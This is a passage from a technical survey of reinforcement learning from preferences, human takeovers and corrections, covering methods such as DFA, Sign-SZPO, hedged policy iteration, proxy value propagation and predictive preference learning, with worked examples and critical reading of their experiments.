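The proof shows that at the minimum, the policy predicts the correct preference probability for every pair. This determines every difference in log-probability, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the differences determine the log-probabilities themselves.

The result is the target policy of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard entropy-regularised algorithm, at temperature $\eta/\beta$. Since $Q^*$ includes a bonus that depends on the temperature, $\eta$ has to match the annotators' consistency. If it doesn't, the policy still ranks the actions correctly but is too random or not random enough.

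Khorasani and colleagues add that the labels could reflect another action value, such as a program's current estimate. Training with the same loss then performs one step of policy improvement on that value. Therefore, if a teacher judges each action by assuming that they would choose all the later ones, the learned log-probabilities give the differences between the teacher's action values, and the policy favours the actions the teacher rates highly.

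The first experiments used six simulated control tasks with known rewards. A program learned action values from the rewards and used them to label which of two actions was better. For each stored state, it compared the action taken there with the action taken in the most similar stored state, and preferred the one with the higher estimated value. DFA matched or beat SAC on four walking, hopping and swimming tasks, and learned to drive a car out of a valley, which SAC failed to do. DFA's scores also fluctuated less during training. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance. But the labels came from values learned from those rewards, so the experiments test only whether the preference loss is a good way to update a policy.

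In the second set, the learner received only preferences. It moved around a 5-by-5 grid with random rewards, and 40% of its moves went in the opposite direction. Simulated annotators compared whole episodes by total reward, and the majority of 500 votes decided each label. DFA learned faster than PPO using a reward model, even when the reward model had twice as much data, and came close to PPO using the true rewards. With 500 votes, an episode that leads by 0.5 in total reward almost always wins, so these labels are far less noisy than one person's would be. However, Khorasani and colleagues saw the same pattern with fewer votes.

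Neither set tests the theorem's main condition, which is that annotators compare two actions by their optimal action values. In the grid, an episode's total reward also depends on luck, while the policy's log-probabilities score only the choices.

### What a policy leaves out

A policy stores how actions compare within a state but not what the state is worth. Cho and colleagues prove that if $\pi^*$ is optimal, the optimal action value has the form

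$$Q^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s) + c(s),$$

and that for any choice of the function $c$, some reward makes $\pi^*$ optimal. The policy therefore has the same blind spot as advantage labels. A program that has only the policy can't choose between starting points or estimate what an unfinished attempt is still worth.

Anchor actions can supply the missing state value. If an anchor action ends the task, the state value is the action's known reward minus $\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$. For *safe*, this gives 1 + 2.20 = 3.20. But each state must have such an anchor, or a chain of known rewards leading to one.

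The estimates are partly reusable with another policy. By the performance difference lemma, with the optimal policy in the teacher's place, the sum of $\alpha\log\pi^*$ along another policy's path is that policy's shortfall from the optimum, apart from its own randomness bonus. The teacher's path, detour and then left, totals −2.70, which is its return of 0.5 minus the optimal 3.20. These sums are enough to compare two complete policies from the same start. To evaluate a single action followed by another policy, the program has to run that policy or learn a value function with the log-probabilities as rewards.

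Even that fails if the task changes, because each log-probability already includes the action's old consequences. Suppose the detour now leads to a dead end that gives no reward. The immediate rewards, 1 for safe and 0 for the detour, are enough to work out that safe is now better. But the stored scores are still −2.20 for safe and −0.12 for the detour, so the policy takes the detour 89% of the time.

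## When the preference model is wrong or no single score exists

The methods so far can recover the size of a value difference from labels only by assuming a link function in advance, nearly always the logistic curve. They also assume that every item has a score. Two recent methods each drop one of these assumptions.

### What a wrong link changes

Suppose that annotators compare whole trajectories, and that the probability of preferring the better one is 0.5 plus 0.1 for each point by which its return is higher. This is a linear link. A researcher who assumes the logistic link would estimate the differences as follows:

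| True difference in return | Share preferring the better trajectory | Estimate with the logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.20 |

A wrong noise level would change every estimate by the same factor, but a wrong link function also distorts the ratios between estimates. Here the true ratio of the largest difference to the smallest is 4, and the estimated ratio is 5.4. Each estimated difference still has the right sign, because most comparisons favor the better option under any link function that rises with the difference and equals one half at zero.

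*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) relies on the sizes of differences in return. Its algorithm, ZPG, makes a small random change to a policy's parameters, runs both versions and asks several annotators to compare each pair of trajectories. It converts the votes into differences in return with a known link function and averages these to estimate how much the change raised or lowered the policy's value. It then moves the parameters along the random change in proportion to that estimate.

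### Following the majority

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, keep the random changes but use only the sign of the difference. Each iteration of the new algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ with one entry per policy parameter, and change the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is small.
2. Run both policies to produce $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ trajectories in each batch.
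3. For each pair, ask an annotator which batch has the higher average return.
4. Take a majority vote. If the changed policy wins, move the parameters by $\alpha v$, and if it loses, move them by $-\alpha v$.

The algorithm never learns the value of a state or an action. It only compares the overall values of two similar policies. For a small change,

$$V(\theta+\mu v) - V(\theta) \approx \mu\,\langle \nabla V(\theta),\, v\rangle,$$

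where the gradient $\nabla V$ is the direction in which the policy's value rises fastest. If the changed policy is better, $v$ points at least partly uphill. If it is worse, $-v$ does.

Most of each step is still perpendicular to the steepest uphill direction. The average uphill component is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$, while the length of $v$ is about $\sqrt d$ for a policy with $d$ parameters. The robot experiments below use roughly 6,000 parameters, which makes the length about 77, so only about 1% of a typical step is in the steepest direction. The perpendicular parts tend to cancel over many steps.

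### The guarantee and its cost

The link has to be smooth, rise with the difference in return, and treat the two items symmetrically. The policy's value also has to change smoothly with its parameters. Zhang and Ying then prove that after $K$ iterations, for a policy drawn at random from those visited,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla V\| \le \sqrt d\;\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{K}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_D = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H}{\sqrt D}\right).$$

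$H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\sigma'(0)$ is the slope of the link at zero, which is higher when annotators are better at telling similar returns apart. A small gradient means that small changes to the parameters would hardly improve the policy, but a very different policy could still be much better.

The last term, $\varepsilon_D$, covers cases where the better policy loses most comparisons. In an example adapted from Zhang and Ying, one policy always receives a reward of 1. The other receives 2 with probability 0.25, and otherwise receives 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. The second policy averages 1.25 but wins only 40% of comparisons. If annotators make no mistakes, collecting more votes only increases confidence that the first policy is better, which is wrong.

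Comparing averages over batches of trajectories helps, and with three trajectories per batch, the second policy wins 51% of the time. Noisy labels can also help. Under a linear link, the average vote always favours the policy with the higher value, because a win by 4 counts four times as much as a win by 1.

By this bound, ignoring logarithms, halving the gradient takes 4 times as many iterations and 16 times as many comparisons in each, or 64 times as many in total. The batches must also be 16 times larger, so the number of trajectories grows 1,024-fold. The corresponding bound for ZPG requires 1,024 times as many labels and 64 times as many trajectories. The bounds therefore suggest that not knowing the link function mainly makes the questions harder. Few people could judge the average of a large batch, and Zhang and Ying accept that small batches are preferable. But if the batch size is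 fixed, collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the last term of the bound.

The number of comparisons in the bound also grows as the cube of the number of parameters. Zhang and Ying argue that this is a worst case and that practical problems are usually much easier.

### Robots with a mismatched link

The experiments tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, starting every method from a policy trained to copy 30 expert trajectories. In each of 1,000 iterations, 101 simulated annotators compared one pair of trajectories. Their preferences followed a logistic link in some runs and a linear one in others. ZPG and the two methods based on DPO and a reward model assumed the logistic link throughout. The evolution strategy, which keeps a randomly changed policy if annotators prefer it, needs no link. The table gives the average return of the final policy over 50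 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The comparison between Sign-SZPO and ZPG is the most informative because they change and test policies in the same way. Under the linear link, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount, as if its learning rate kept changing.

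However, a lower score under the linear link can have causes other than a mismatch. The evolution strategy lost 415 points on Hopper even though it uses no link. The linear annotators were also noisier when returns were close. The reward-model method did badly even with the correct link, so its scores are weak evidence about the effect of mismatch.

ZPG's direction is also less reliable than this explanation suggests. Suppose a changed policy loses five comparisons by 1 point each and wins a sixth by 4. The changed policy is worse on average, but the logistic estimates from the first table add up to 2.20 − 5 × 0.41 = +0.15, so ZPG would move towards it. An average of 48% of votes favour it, so with enough votes the majority would correctly reject it. In a small grid world with random moves, where such reversals were possible, ZPG reached about the same final return as Sign-SZPO but took longer.

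The experiments used far more labels than most methods that fit a score. A run used 101,000 labels, while Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for their simulated robots, though the tasks and starting points differed. Sign-SZPO reduces all 101 votes in an iteration to one sign, uses it for one step, then discards it, whereas a reward model can learn from the same label many times. Zhang and Ying always compared single trajectories, so they did not test large batches, and they left human annotators to future work.

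### Learning the link from the labels

With a fixed dataset of single decisions, it may be possible to learn the link along with the scores. Suppose A scores 2 higher than B, and B scores 2 higher than C. The linear annotators above would prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 90% of the time. Under the logistic link, these shares imply score differences of 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 1.70, so the logistic link can't be right.

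Kallus (2025) proves in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that, with enough chains of this kind, the labels determine the scores up to a constant in each state and one overall scale, even if the link is unknown. If the labels compared actions by a teacher's action value, the same argument would give the relative sizes of the teacher's advantages.

The most successful of Kallus's methods estimates the link separately for each candidate policy, based on how often annotators prefer the response that the policy favours by a given amount. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons and ten possible actions, DPO did well when the link was logistic and worse as the link moved further from logistic. Kallus's method did best throughout. The proofs assume that the allowed policies include the exact best one, and that annotators' choices depend only on a difference in scores.

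### Preferences that form a cycle

That last assumption can also fail. Suppose someone chooses between three routes by picking the one that is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose option A beats B on speed and safety, B beats C on speed and scenery, and C beats A on safety and scenery. An annotator who prefers whichever option wins on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Majority preferences can form the same cycle even when each annotator has a consistent ranking, as happens if three annotators each care about only one criterion, different for each.

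A Bradley-Terry model will fit such labels anyway. If the preferred route wins 90% of the time in each pair and every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A policy that always chooses A would then score as well as any other, even though people prefer C to A 90% of the time.

If the dataset has ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.83 for A, 0 for C and −0.83 for B. The model ranks A first and predicts that it beats C 70% of the time, although A actually loses to C 90% of the time. The ranking depends on which pair the researchers happened to ask about most often.

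### Markov decision contests

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* replaces the reward with a preference margin. For any two state-action pairs $x$ and $y$, the margin $M(x,y)$ is positive if $x$ is preferred to $y$, and $M(y,x) = -M(x,y)$. One choice of margin is the probability that $x$ is preferred, minus one half, which gives A a margin of 0.4 over B when A is preferred with probability 0.9. A Markov decision contest is a Markov decision process with such a margin in place of the reward function.

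To compare two policies, let $w^\pi(x)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on $x$ in the long run. The average margin of $\pi$ over another policy $\rho$ is

$$\bar M(\pi,\rho) = \sum_{x,y} w^\pi(x)\,w^\rho(y)\,M(x,y).$$

A policy is optimal if its average margin over every other policy is zero or more. In the route example, the only optimal policy chooses each route a third of the time. Always choosing A is not optimal because it loses to always choosing C.

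The optimal shares depend on the sizes of the margins as well as their signs. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, the shares are 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C.

An optimal policy always exists if every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. The optimal policy may have to choose actions at random, but its choices depend only on the current state. A linear program can provably find it exactly. With 1,000 states and four actions, the program has 5,001 variables, even though there are $4^{1000}$ policies that always take the same action in a given state.

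### When a contest has a reward after all

The contest reduces to an ordinary decision process if margins add up along every chain:

$$M(x,z) = M(x,y) + M(y,z).$$

The margin is then a difference in rewards, $r(x) - r(y)$, and the optimal policies are those with the highest average reward.

Even when preferences contain no cycles, margins can rank policies wrongly. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward, and we use the preference probability minus one half as the margin. These margins are not additive, because probabilities flatten out near 1. In the earlier gambling example, the policy worth 1.25 would then lose narrowly to the policy worth 1. The proposed remedy is to fit the margin inside the logistic function, as $\sigma(M(x,y))$, which recovers the difference in rewards. But this requires the correct link, so allowing for cycles does not remove the problem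 of an unknown link.

### Hedged policy iteration

For large problems, the researchers propose an algorithm called hedged policy iteration (HPI). It gives each state-action pair a temporary reward, which is its average margin over what the current policy does:

$$c^\pi(x) = \sum_y w^\pi(y)\,M(x,y).$$

Summing these rewards over time gives state and action values that obey the Bellman equation. A version of the performance difference lemma also holds, so a learner that favours actions with a high value relative to a teacher does at least as well as that teacher.

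With cyclic preferences, however, repeating this improvement may never end. If the teacher always chooses B, then A has the highest value and the learner switches to A. Relative to A, the best choice is C, and relative to C it is B again. HPI therefore changes the policy gradually and averages over the whole run:

1. Run the current policy and record how often it visits each state-action pair.
2. Calculate the action values $Q$ relative to that policy.
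3. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. After the last round, return a policy whose visits match the average over all rounds.

After $K$ rounds, no policy can beat the resulting policy by an average margin of more than a constant times $\sqrt{\log|A|/K}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The constant is larger when policies take longer to settle.

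Experiments on 13 simulated control tasks compared HPI with SPPO, an earlier algorithm for pairwise preferences. In 11 of the tasks, the margin was the difference in known rewards. HPI learned significantly faster than SPPO on six of these 11 and slower on one. This is mostly evidence about how detailed the feedback is, since SPPO spreads a trajectory's result evenly over its steps, while HPI uses a margin at each step. A variant of HPI that averaged the margins over longer stretches performed worse in most tasks.

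The other two tasks had cyclic preferences. In the one with a walking robot, height was preferred to speed, speed to stability, and stability to height, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. HPI learned faster than SPPO on both tasks, and its walking policy divided its time more evenly among the three as training went on. These tests did not include a policy trained on a fitted Bradley-Terry reward, so they don't measure how much harm such a reward would do.

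HPI also did better than SPPO on most tasks when it had to learn the margins from 100,000 comparisons. But those comparisons came from trajectories recorded while the algorithms trained with the true margins, so they already included fairly good behaviour. None of the experiments used human labels.

### What a teacher could pass on

A teacher with cyclic preferences has no fixed action values to give a learner. HPI's values are relative to one policy and change when that policy changes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Values relative to a teacher who always chooses B can help a learner beat that teacher by choosing A, but they rank C last even though C beats A.

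The learner needs the margins themselves to find a policy that no other policy beats. With 1,000 state-action pairs, it needs 499,500 margins instead of 1,000 scores, unless a model can generalise between them. The learner also has to repeat the whole optimisation if its environment changes or its own policy can't represent the original solution.

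## Learning values from human takeovers and corrections

People who supervise a robot or a self-driving car can take over the controls when they don't like what it is doing. A takeover is an implicit preference label $(s, a^+, a^-)$, since it shows that in state $s$ the person preferred their own action $a^+$ to the learner's action $a^-$. Collecting these labels takes little extra effort if somebody has to watch the machine anyway. But it is harder to know what they measure, because the person wasn't answering a specific question.

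### Taking over when the values differ

One possible meaning comes from a method in which the teacher is a program and its values, as in AggreVaTe, are available as numbers. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, call it Teacher-Student Shared Control. The teacher takes control in state $s$ if

$$V^T(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim L}\big[Q^T(s,a)\big] > \varepsilon.$$

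The left-hand side is the expected loss from the learner's action, which is the teacher's advantage with the sign reversed. In the cyclist example, the river path loses 2 minutes according to the teacher's values. The teacher insists on the main road if the threshold is 1 but allows the river path if it is 3, and the learner then gains 6 minutes by riding round the park. A higher threshold therefore lets the learner find routes that the teacher's values underrate.

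The performance difference lemma limits what this tolerance can cost. While the teacher is in control, the expected advantage is zero, and while the learner is in control, it is at least $-\varepsilon$. If $M$ is the mixed policy that results from sharing control, then

$$V^M(s_0) \ge V^T(s_0) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\beta$ is the teacher's share of the control. In the driving experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 1.2 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so the bound allows a loss of up to 120, which is a weak guarantee. It also applies only to the mixed policy. The learner may do worse alone, especially if it has relied on the teacher often, so Xue and colleagues penalise it for the step before each takeover.

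In earlier methods, the teacher took over whenever the learner's action differed too much from its own. Suppose the learner wants to overtake a slow car but a cautious teacher would stay behind it. The teacher would take over every time, so the learner would never overtake. The value rule lets the learner overtake as long as the estimated value of moving out isn't much lower than that of staying behind.

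The researchers tested this in a driving simulator with strong, medium and weak teachers, taken from different stages of another program's training. The learner reached a similar score with all three within 200,000 steps. Two earlier methods did much worse with the medium and weak teachers, because in those methods the teacher's own performance limited the learner's.

However, these results depend on observed rewards. Ten networks learned the teacher's action values from the rewards observed during 50,000 steps of its driving. The teacher also took over when the networks disagreed too much. The learner then trained on rewards too, which helps explain why a weak teacher did so little harm. Xue and colleagues warn that the method may not work without rewards.

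The same rule suggests how to learn from a person when there are no rewards. If people took over exactly when the loss exceeded $\varepsilon$, each takeover would show that the learner's action was worse than the person's usual choice by more than $\varepsilon$, and each step without a takeover would show that it was worse by at most $\varepsilon$. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the decision to intervene as a noisy choice that depends on what the person expects the robot to do.

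### Proxy values of +1 and −1

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use a simpler approach. They don't model the decision to take over. Instead, they give the person's action $a^+$ a value of +1 and the overridden action $a^-$ a value of −1, and fit a network to both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a^+)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a^-)+1\big)^2\Big].$$

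Most steps have no label, so a second loss spreads the values to other states by temporal-difference learning with no reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

The program minimises the sum of the two losses and trains the policy to choose high-valued actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, if an action leads directly to a state where the person demonstrated an action worth +1, its value moves towards 0.99. The value of an action ten steps earlier moves towards about 0.90.

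The resulting numbers are proxy values, which can indicate which action a person would choose but do not estimate return or how much better that action is. Suppose a person overrides the learner in both states of the two-state task, choosing safe over detour and right over left. By the original teacher's action values, these choices improve on the learner's by 0.5 and 2.5, but the proxy gap is 2 in both cases. Similarly, a small steering correction gets the same labels as a manoeuvre that prevents a crash.

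The method can also assign high values to actions that lead into trouble. Suppose the learner drifts towards a barrier and the person then steers away. The best action in the takeover state has a value of +1, so the second loss moves the value of the drift towards 0.99. The −1 affects only the overridden action and any similar actions to which the network generalises.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in methods that give a bonus for human actions. It trains one value function on the task reward alone and a second that also includes the bonus. The second uses the first to value the next state, so the bonus can't spread back to earlier states. But this solution requires a task reward.

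Peng and colleagues considered using +1 and −1 as rewards instead of values. This isn't possible for the overridden action because nobody knows where it would have led. Rewarding only the human actions creates a worse problem, since the learner can get more reward by driving badly enough that the person takes over. In a preliminary test, the policy learned nothing useful.

In the main experiments, people supervised the learner in driving simulators. The next table gives results on new roads after training in which the supervisors used a keyboard. TD3 is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with access to rewards. HG-DAgger imitates the person's actions, and IWR imitates both the person's and the learner's actions but gives more weight to the person's.

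| Method | Total steps | Human steps | Crashes in training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 70.0% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 46.5% |
| Proxy values, labels only | 40,500 | 13,500 | 70 | 22.0% |
| Proxy values with task reward | 40,000 | 12,800 | 30 | 75.5% |
| Proxy values | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 85.7% |

The difference between 22.0% and 85.7% suggests that spreading the values is essential, despite the problem with drifting into trouble. Adding the task reward didn't help. In a second simulator, CARLA, the method succeeded 73% of the time, while IWR succeeded 60% of the time and TD3 never succeeded after a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the method learned to drive in 16 minutes.

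Two design choices also mattered. Half of each training batch came from takeovers, so that the learner didn't forget short but important demonstrations, such as accelerating from a standstill. The learner never added random noise to its actions, because people found jittery driving tiring and hard to correct.

These results are promising, but the comparisons are small. The study had five participants, and the other methods with human supervisors apparently had only one run each. Peng and colleagues also reported the best version of each policy from training, judged by task scores that the learner never saw. In a real task without such scores, someone would have to choose the version another way.

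### Applying a takeover to the states ahead

A person who prevents an accident also prevents the learner from visiting the states just before it, so the learner gets no labels there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* fills this gap with predictions:

1. The program predicts where the learner would go if it repeated its current action for ten steps, and shows this path to the person.
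2. If the path looks dangerous, the person takes over with action $a^+$ instead of the learner's $a^-$.
3. The program records the preference for $a^+$ over $a^-$ in the current state and in the next $L$ predicted states.
4. It trains the policy on these labels with the contrastive preference loss for single actions, and also to imitate the person's actual actions.

There is no separate value network. As in contrastive preference learning, any information about value is in the policy's log-probabilities.

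The person never chose an action in the predicted states. A gentle turn may be right now but too weak three steps later, when the car is closer to the barrier. A longer horizon $L$ therefore covers more of the dangerous states but makes the labels less accurate. The paper's bound on the learner's shortfall from the person's policy $P$ includes both effects:

$$V^P(s_0)-V^L(s_0) \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{\frac{\delta_{\text{fit}} + 4(\alpha M+\log 2)\,\delta_{\text{label}}}{2\alpha} + \frac{\alpha M^2}{8}} + 2\,\delta_{\text{state}}\right].$$

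- $\delta_{\text{state}}$ measures the difference between the states with labels and the states the learner visits.
- $\delta_{\text{label}}$ measures the difference between the copied labels and those the person's and learner's actual choices in each state would give.
- $\delta_{\text{fit}}$ is how much worse the learner's preference loss is than the person's own policy would have.
- $U$ is the largest difference between two of the person's action values in any state, $M$ limits the differences between log-probabilities, and $\alpha$ is the scale in the preference loss.

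Extending the horizon should lower $\delta_{\text{state}}$ and raise $\delta_{\text{label}}$. The bound accounts for this trade-off but guarantees little. With $\alpha = 0.1$, as in the experiments, and $M = 3$, the expression in brackets is 0.34 even if all three errors are zero. A label error of 0.01 raises it to 0.56, more than half of the largest possible shortfall. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces the term that remains when the errors are zero, but magnifies the effect of label errors.

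In the experiments, the method did better than proxy values and needed less help:

| Task | Who took over | Success: proxy values | Success: predictive | Expert steps: proxy values | Expert steps: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | People | 46% | 76% | 4,900 | 2,900 |
| Driving | A trained program | 56% | 80% | 2,500 | 1,200 |
| Wiping a table | A trained program | 58% | 80% | 2,300 | 200 |
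| Fitting a ring over a peg | A trained program | 35% | 51% | 49,000 | 48,000 |

The driving run with people took 12 minutes. Proxy values did worse here than in Peng and colleagues' experiment, but training with people lasted only 10,000 steps instead of 40,000.

When the trained program served as the driving expert, the full method succeeded 81% of the time after 10,000 steps. Imitation alone reached 42% and the preference loss alone 4%. Replacing the learner's rejected actions with random ones lowered success to 38%, so it matters which mistake the expert corrected. A horizon of four steps worked best, and longer ones eventually reduced performance, which is consistent with the bound.

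In the two robot-arm tasks, the simulated expert took over when the ten-step partial return along the predicted path fell below a threshold, so its takeovers are not evidence about how people decide to intervene.

### Preferences from before and after a correction

The timing of a person's intervention may also reveal something about the behaviour that came before it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. The data for each correction included the robot's planned path, when the person stopped it, and the path the person chose instead.

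They built preference pairs in four ways:

- **Whole path.** The average value along the corrected path is higher than along the rest of the planned path.
- **Moment by moment.** The program divides both paths into 30 matching points, and each point on the corrected path is better.
- **Steady decline.** Each moment before the correction is better than the next.
- **Peak and decline.** The robot's behaviour improves up to an unknown moment and then gets worse until the person steps in. The program alternates between estimating that moment and fitting the values.

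A small network gave each moment a value from features such as the arm's distance from a possible goal and its direction of movement. The link function was the cumulative normal curve, similar to the logistic.

The value function can't be observed, so the researchers tested it indirectly. In goal inference, the program compared possible goals spaced one centimetre apart and favoured those that made the preference pairs most likely. In correction forecasting, a second network used up to ten seconds of past values to predict how soon the person would step in. The next table gives average results from the tests used to choose the settings. The goal error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

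| Preference pairs | Goal error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak and decline | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

The path after a correction was best for finding the goal, and the behaviour before it was best for predicting its timing. A combined method kept separate values for the moment-by-moment and steady-decline pairs. It performed well on both tests, including with people whose corrections weren't in the training data, but it wasn't significantly better than the best single method on either.

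The evidence that these are people's values is limited. During training, the program was given the true goal and adjusted the value function to make that goal the most likely one, so the values didn't come from preferences alone. The forecasts also used the true goal, and they used only recordings that ended in a correction, so they don't test whether the values can distinguish a run that needs correcting from one that doesn't.

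The steady-decline pairs are the same kind of label that Meunier and colleagues used for a robot that followed another robot. A score trained to fall over time will help predict an event at the end, even if people's opinion of the robot didn't fall steadily. If the arm moved towards the right place before making a mistake, these pairs would label that early progress as a decline.

Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy on the learned values, so they do not show whether a robot that maximised those values would need fewer corrections.

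### When nobody intervenes

Most steps have no takeover. Peng and colleagues treat these steps as consistent with what the person wants, but acknowledge that this requires an attentive supervisor. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that IWR and a similar method go further by training the robot to repeat its own actions whenever nobody intervenes.

Bad actions that a person misses look the same in the data as actions they approve of, so how much approval we can infer when a person doesn't intervene depends on how closely they are watching. Suppose 10% of a learner's actions are bad, and the person never overrides a good one. If the person catches 90% of the bad actions, only about 1% of the actions they leave alone are bad. If they are distracted half the time and catch 45%, the figure is nearly 6%.

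*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes learning from the kind of feedback people choose to give as well as from its content. For example, if someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, they probably thought switching it off was more appropriate. Leaving the robot alone is also informative, but only if the person noticed what it was doing and had time to respond.

People also seem to judge a robot's recent progress rather than each action on its own. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. They trained separate value functions on the task rewards and used them to score the robots' actions. The gap in value between the robot's action and the best available action was almost the same whether or not the person took over. People tended to take over after the state value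 had stopped rising or had fallen.

Methods that assume a takeover identifies a bad action have a serious problem, because the overridden action may have been reasonable and the mistake may have happened earlier. The researchers propose a different model, in which the chance of a takeover depends on recent progress, measured as $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$. Simulations with this model ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people did. This agreement is encouraging, but six algorithms is a small sample and the researchers had tuned the model on human data.

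The human actions weren't reliably good either. They often failed to raise the state value, and the final policy's actions generally had values at least as high in the same states. Some differences may reflect equally valid strategies, such as grasping an object from the other side. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality. Labeling every human action +1 ignores this variation.

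Late interventions make the labels harder to interpret. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that people sometimes reacted too slowly or waited to see whether the learner would recover. If a person takes over just before a car hits a tree, the learner may learn to avoid the tree but not to stay on the road. In a test with a simulated humanoid and equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

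But a later takeover can be more useful. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), a robot trained to open a drawer succeeded 42% of the time after training with immediate takeovers and 78% after training with takeovers at step 80, with the same number of expert actions in each case. The two results are compatible because the first experiment measured delay from the robot's mistakes, while *TimelyDAgger* measured it from the start of an attempt. Taking over immediately may use up expert actions on parts of the task that the robot can already do.

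Zhu and colleagues deal with delay by asking people how late they were. After each takeover, the person rates the situation from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that has happened or is no longer avoidable. The program treats this rating as the amount of accumulated error, or cost, that the person tolerated before stepping in. It then builds a preference pair only when the ratings support one:

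| Segment with a takeover | Segment without a takeover | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 3, so cost above 3 | Tolerance 1, so cost at most 1 | The first segment is worse |
| Tolerance 1, so cost above 1 | Tolerance 3, so cost at most 3 | No conclusion |

The absence of a takeover therefore counts less when the person was being tolerant or inattentive. The program fits a cost to each step with the Bradley-Terry model and trains the policy to imitate the person and avoid high costs.

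On a simulated highway with human supervisors, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. A method that treated most steps without a takeover as good drove fastest but failed every time. When the program used the tolerance levels people had been told to aim for instead of their own ratings, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%.

Besides the preference pairs, the program needed examples in which it added random errors to the person's actions and set the cost equal to the size of the error. Without these examples, the policy failed on 99% of its drives. They help keep the cost function realistic, but using them means assuming that the person's action was right and that any departure from it is bad.

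## Reading a teacher's values out of a preference-trained language model

Learning from takeovers requires a person to be present while the learner practises. Developers of language models often already have a teacher that doesn't require this, a large model they have trained on people's preferences between responses. Under one interpretation of that training, the scores the model computes for each possible next word are action values, even though nobody trained it to output them.

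### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the prefix gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic. The discount factor is usually 1.

For each token $a$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a number $z(s,a)$, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

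$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{z(s,b)}}.$$

Annotators normally compare complete responses, which may be hundreds of tokens long. A state value would measure how promising an unfinished response is, which these comparisons don't measure directly.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains a language model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes that a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the ideal policy earns a high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the model before preference training. This policy maximises

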